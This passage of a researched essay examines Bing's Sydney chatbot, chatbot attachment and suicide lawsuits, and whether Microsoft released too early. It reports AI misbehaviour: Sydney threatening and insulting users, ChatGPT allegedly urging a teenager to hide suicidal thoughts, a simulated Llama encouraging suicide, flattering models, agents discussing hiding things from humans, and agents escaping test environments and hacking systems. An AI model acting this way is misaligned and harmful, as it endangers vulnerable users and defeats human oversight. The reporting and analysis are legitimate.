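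The figures on attachment fall far short of "most". First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* reports OpenAI's own estimate, published in October 2025, that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, though, that is 1.2 million people. The estimate is based on signs of unusual reliance, so it would miss somebody who chats for company most evenings without much distress. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and the share must be far higher among users of an app like Replika. On this evidence, Douthat was wrong about the typical user but right that many people would want the company.

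### What the lawsuits allege

Some of these attachments have led to lawsuits. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, displaced his family and friends, and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. The complaint quotes it as offering to be "the first place where someone actually sees you". OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and both accounts could be true of a long enough conversation.

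That August, OpenAI told the New York Times that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Sydney two and a half years earlier. Lu and colleagues produced a similar effect in a conversation between Llama and a simulated user in emotional distress. Llama drifted away from the assistant's end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers could mitigate this by keeping the model's activations within their normal range.

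In November 2025, seven more lawsuits were filed against OpenAI on a single day. In four, the plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for suicides, and in the other three, people said it had provoked their mental health crises. In January 2026, Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI settled, on confidential terms, five cases brought by families whose children had died by suicide or attempted it. A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. Because lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes, they also cannot show whether an ordinary lonely user ends up better or worse off. That would require comparing such users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

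The mirror comparison fits these allegations better than it fit Sydney, which argued with Roose about his own marriage. The Raine complaint alleges that a chatbot took up a boy's despair and returned it to him in sympathetic language. The Convivial Society had warned in February 2023 that a chatbot could reinforce the darkest thoughts of somebody in a fragile state without having any intention of its own. How strongly a chatbot reflects its user depends largely on how agreeable a company has trained it to be. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and First Things reports that the change dismayed people who had liked the older model's flattery, including members of a forum called MyBoyfriendIsAI.

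### Douthat on AI since

When Douthat returned to the subject in April 2025, his argument no longer depended on anyone being fooled. He told Reason that AI could do harm without making all work obsolete, if it was good at producing addictive videos and artificial friends that replace real ones, and he said this was already happening. His concern was now demographic as well as cultural. He argued that people who live virtually spend less time on the casual socializing that leads to friendship, romance and children, so each new substitute makes it harder for families and whole nations to continue.

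Liz Wolfe, one of Douthat's interviewers, asked whether he was blaming technology for the loss of customs that had been fading anyway. He replied that a technology heightens tendencies already present in a culture, much as an environment can cause a gene to be expressed. This is close to his 2023 argument, but applied to a society rather than an individual user. It is also easier to defend, because loneliness and distrust of institutions were rising before chatbots existed, and he did not claim that the internet alone had caused them. He wanted people to learn to master the machines rather than get rid of them.

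By the following winter he was describing AI as something outside us. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, Douthat (2026) compared himself to a European in 1500 judging the Americas from the reports of explorers who had every reason to exaggerate. Some of the people he talks to expect another internet, others an industrial revolution, and others a complete break in human history. He did not know who was right, but he advised anyone who thought it was all hype to spend time on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another, with no user to reflect. They debate consciousness, invent religions and discuss how to hide things from humans.

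## Whether Microsoft released the chatbot too soon

Most people who wrote about Sydney in February 2023 asked a more immediate question than Douthat did, which was whether Microsoft should have let the public use the chatbot yet. Several thought the company had rushed. Others thought odd behavior from a chatbot labelled as a preview was nothing to be angry about. Reporting over the next three years has supported the first group's view more than the second's, though not on every point.

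### The charge of haste

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had filtered ChatGPT's toxic output fairly well, so it was "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the remark in *AI #1* (2023), his roundup of the week's events. In the NPR story that WHYY published, Narayanan acknowledged that a company trying to anticipate every kind of conversation might take so long that its competitors undercut it. He found it very unclear where to draw the line, but was sure that Microsoft had not released the chatbot responsibly.

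Mowshowitz agreed that Microsoft had rushed the release, although the transcripts bothered him less. He thought Roose had coaxed Sydney the way reporters coax human sources, and that its answer about a shadow self was a good response to the question. If a chatbot sometimes developed an attitude, he could restart the chat. False information worried him more. He cited a test of Bing Chat on recent major news, in which 7 of 15 answers contained errors, typically mixed in with accurate details. The test was small, but the result suggests that the product wasn't ready to be used as a search engine, even when it was polite. Thompson thought the focus on facts missed the point, but that doesn't justify the release, because Microsoft was offering search.

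### Branwen's hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suspected that Microsoft had never had the guardrails that Narayanan accused it of removing. Branwen made the argument in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing the risks of AI. ChatGPT had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly. This requires many ratings and is technically difficult. Branwen doubted that OpenAI would share its ratings, or that Microsoft could have reproduced the process in the two and a half months since ChatGPT came out. Branwen thought an engineer with a deadline would choose the easier method of fine-tuning the model to imitate sample dialogues.

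A model trained only to imitate helpful samples still has everything else it learned from the web, including how to write like a jilted teenager, and its training has never penalised it for writing that way. In an ordinary conversation it imitates the samples. When a conversation strays from anything in them, each strange reply goes into the script and makes another more likely, but ChatGPT tended to return to normal. Bing's search function could make the problem worse by fetching news stories about Sydney and adding them to the script. Branwen's account would explain why Sydney kept returning to its love for Roose.

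Microsoft confirmed part of this in March 2023, when it said that the model was an early version of GPT-4. Branwen then added a note claiming that the whole idea had been confirmed, but Microsoft had not said how the model was trained. The evidence that the model lacked feedback training is indirect. In a detailed talk on how the company had made the chatbot safe, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new models, described filters and fine-tuning but did not mention human ratings. In March, Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, mentioned feedback training when describing an update, and Branwen inferred that the earlier version had lacked it.

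In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Branwen called the Journal's story further proof that Microsoft had skipped the feedback training. But the advice Branwen quoted was that the model needed "more training", which could mean many things, so it is much better evidence that Microsoft hurried than that it skipped a particular technique.

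Mowshowitz thought Branwen's explanation was the most likely. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about AI risk, agreed on his blog, Cold Takes, but said he had no inside information. Their agreement adds no new evidence, and the part of the explanation about training is still a guess, though a good one.

### What Microsoft could have found before the launch

Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president, defended the release as the only way to find such faults, telling NPR that a company can find only so much in a lab and has to test with customers. Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters, but he said the company did not regret the decision.

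Microsoft had tested the chatbot, and Bird described a program that simulated thousands of harmful conversations to help the company improve its filters. But Branwen pointed out that a filter for violence has nothing obvious to catch in a long, needy message full of emoji. Mowshowitz granted that no team a company hires can match the whole internet, though he still thought Microsoft could have done far better at red-teaming, which means having people try to make a system misbehave before others do. The conversations support him, since neither Roose's nor von Hagen's took any technical skill.

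Some users had seen Sydney misbehave before the launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, gave a timeline in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023). It begins in March 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and withdrew it within a day because users had provoked it into racist remarks. In June 2022 the company published a Responsible AI Standard, and on 2 February 2023 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that AI must be built and used responsibly. The last item is a complaint about Sydney on Microsoft's own support forum, dated 23 November 2022. The user had threatened to report the chatbot, and it had replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

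Fortune (2023) reported that such complaints apparently came from users in India. Futurism described another exchange from the same thread, dated 5 December. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still chief executive of Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October, and accused the user who corrected it of spreading disinformation. Futurism could not verify the transcripts. But in the Twitter exchange, as in the *Avatar* argument two months later, the chatbot stated an out-of-date fact, was corrected and then accused the user. Sydney was not yet famous in December, so there was no well-known example to copy.

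The thread is weaker evidence for Marcus's suspicion that the company knew about the problem and carried on. It shows that the information was on Microsoft's website, but not that whoever set the launch date had read it. After the launch, Parakhin wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without any negative feedback of this type. If the thread is genuine, he was mistaken, though he may not have known. Even that would damage Mehdi's defence, because a company that relies on real users to find faults has to read what they report.

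Microsoft could also have argued that complaints about an older model were less useful for judging the new one. It told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing for more than a year. In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported a complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said some of the staff thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this.

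Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, as Sydney, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #12*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told the company's directors about the breach. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which also summarises Hagey's reporting, lists this among the reasons the directors came to distrust him before they briefly removed him in November 2023. Microsoft at first said that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4 but later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which recounts a New Yorker investigation.

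The accounts disagree about who was to blame. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman allowed the test, but according to Madhyamam's, OpenAI advised against it and Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft has written that it and OpenAI set up the joint board's procedures in 2021 to review models before their first release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. This is consistent with the other accounts if the board reviewed the model after people in India were already using it. Nobody has established whether the person who complained on 23 November was talking to GPT-4 or an older model. Even so, Microsoft had tried the new model on the public before February, so it had a chance to learn how the model behaved.

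A tester can find serious faults in a model and still support its release. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its launch, did both, as he recounts in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. OpenAI gave testers a version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but it failed to do so when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz told OpenAI that the model was nowhere near under control, but that he supported the launch because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. He saved his strongest warning for the next generation of models.

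### Google and the date

Microsoft's own statements show that competition affected its schedule, but not that it determined the launch date. Fortune (2023) reported that, in the week of the launch, Microsoft executives said they had been working on the project since the previous summer and that the excitement over ChatGPT had made it more urgent. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, spoke publicly of a race.

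Branwen also inferred that Microsoft had a hard deadline to release Sydney just before Google announced a chatbot. If that was the plan, it failed, because Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft's event. Microsoft did become the first big technology company with a search chatbot that the public could try. Branwen also thought that only intense pressure from the top could explain why Microsoft kept the chatbot running after so many embarrassments. But managers may just as well have considered the embarrassments minor, which is what Mehdi said in public. The summer start also weakens the claim that Microsoft had only two and a half months. Branwen conceded in a footnote that it might have been closer to six months, but thought even that was too short to copy methods that OpenAI and DeepMind had been developing for more than six years.

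OpenAI's reported warning is the best evidence that Microsoft could have waited and chose not to. OpenAI had built the model, but it also competed with Microsoft for some customers and had reason to want the blame to fall elsewhere. Narayanan's point about being undercut explains Microsoft's choice but does little to excuse it, since every company in a race can say the same. Marcus thought Microsoft's launch had forced Google to abandon its own caution.

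### Whether the preview did any harm

In Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), John Gruber was not convinced that Microsoft had shipped the chatbot too soon, though a friend had joked about shipping a product and telling people not to use it a lot. Gruber argued that Microsoft had clearly marked it as a beta, and that neither the wild conversations nor the wrong answers seemed to have hurt anyone. "But I don't know," he added. He then quoted Roose's fear that such systems would learn to talk people into destructive acts, and observed that a chatbot that tries to persuade people to leave their spouses already existed.

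Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text, had fewer doubts. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023) he wrote that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed none of them. He thought Marcus's question about what Microsoft knew was suited to chemical spills and too grand for a cheeky chatbot. He suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached, say, 0.001 per cent of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also feared that if experts called every sulky reply a dangerous failure, the public would learn to dismiss their warnings before the serious failures came. He cited anti-nuclear campaigners as a precedent, believing they had prolonged the world's reliance on fossil fuels while certain they were saving the world.

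John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave a technical reason for the same restraint. He argued that a model can write that its rules matter more than not harming someone without intending to harm anyone, or even having any rules. His example of a real failure was output that causes somebody to kill themselves. By that standard, Sydney's threats were not a failure. The later lawsuits over suicides allege this kind of failure in other products, so a count of zero no longer serves as a general defence of chatbots.

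Aaronson was mainly arguing against people who wanted to stop the development of language models or take them away from the public. His argument is much weaker against a delay of some months for more training, which is roughly what OpenAI reportedly advised. It also doesn't refute Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, who told TIME that Sydney was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". Leahy was predicting what later systems would do, so the number of people killed by February 2023 has little bearing on his claim.

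The preview was also less contained than the word suggests, having reached a million testers by the time Mehdi spoke to NPR. According to *AI #1*, people could move up the waitlist by making Bing their default search engine and Microsoft's Edge their default browser, a method better suited to winning customers than to choosing testers. In a comment on a post by Lizka on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that OpenAI was running a huge behavioural experiment on its users without the oversight given to research on human subjects. The same objection can be made to Mehdi's defence, because if the release was a test, the users were its subjects. Those users had at least signed up for a preview, whereas the users in India did not know they were trying GPT-4. Semafor credited Microsoft with a history of leadership on AI ethics, but argued that disclosing the Indian tests was the least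 that the company's own principle of transparency required.

Branwen argued that a preview cannot contain what people publish about it. By 16 February Bing was retrieving Branwen's comments about Sydney and working them into the character. Future models would train on the articles and screenshots, so the character would outlast any changes Microsoft made to its own system. In August 2024 a Twitter user got Meta's Llama 3.1, in a version without chat training, to imitate Sydney and rant about Roose. Branwen was right that the character would survive, but it is unclear whether this does any harm, since such a model can imitate most well-known characters with a suitable prompt.

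### Objections that a delay would not have met

Benj Edwards, a journalist at Ars Technica, objected to the product's design as well as its state at release. In a remark that Willison posted on 16 February 2023, he called it deeply unethical to give "a superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company, and deeply manipulative to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings. More training might have reduced the lies, but a calmer and kinder chatbot could give just as strong an impression of having feelings. "Manipulative" is probably unfair to Microsoft, which had asked for a courteous search helper and got Sydney by accident. The word better describes companion apps, whose customers pay for simulated affection.

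Ezra Klein, Douthat's fellow columnist at the Times, argued later that month that people were paying too much attention to the technology and too little to the business models behind it. He asked whom these systems would serve, since a chatbot that could manipulate Roose's feelings for no reason could also do so for an advertiser. Klein thought Microsoft had rushed the release for commercial reasons, but a slower launch would not have answered his question.

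Klein comes closer to Douthat than the critics who thought Microsoft had rushed. Narayanan and Marcus were judging one company's decision, and Microsoft could have met much of their criticism by waiting, testing more and disclosing what it had found. Douthat asked what the technology would become once people wanted it, which helps explain why he didn't discuss the launch date. A few more months of training might well have made Microsoft's chatbot as dull as the first ChatGPT, but his question would have come up again when another company was willing to sell a chatbot with a personality like Sydney's. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, predicted in February 2023 that if Microsoft restricted its chatbot, a dozen others would fill the gap. Two years later, in *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited*, he called the restrictions a temporary blip. He also agreed with Microsoft's Kevin Scott that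 it was good to have the argument in the open.

Douthat treats what people want as the driving force, but companies also decide what to offer them. Microsoft's choice to launch when it did let people try Sydney, and many were upset when the company restricted it.

### Release rules by late 2026

Companies continued to rush releases after Sydney. The Sun Journal reported that in 2024 OpenAI's testers squeezed their safety evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees. Governments have since begun to intervene. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, six companies,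 including OpenAI and Google but not Microsoft, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Commission's first formal investigations may concern testing before release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research.
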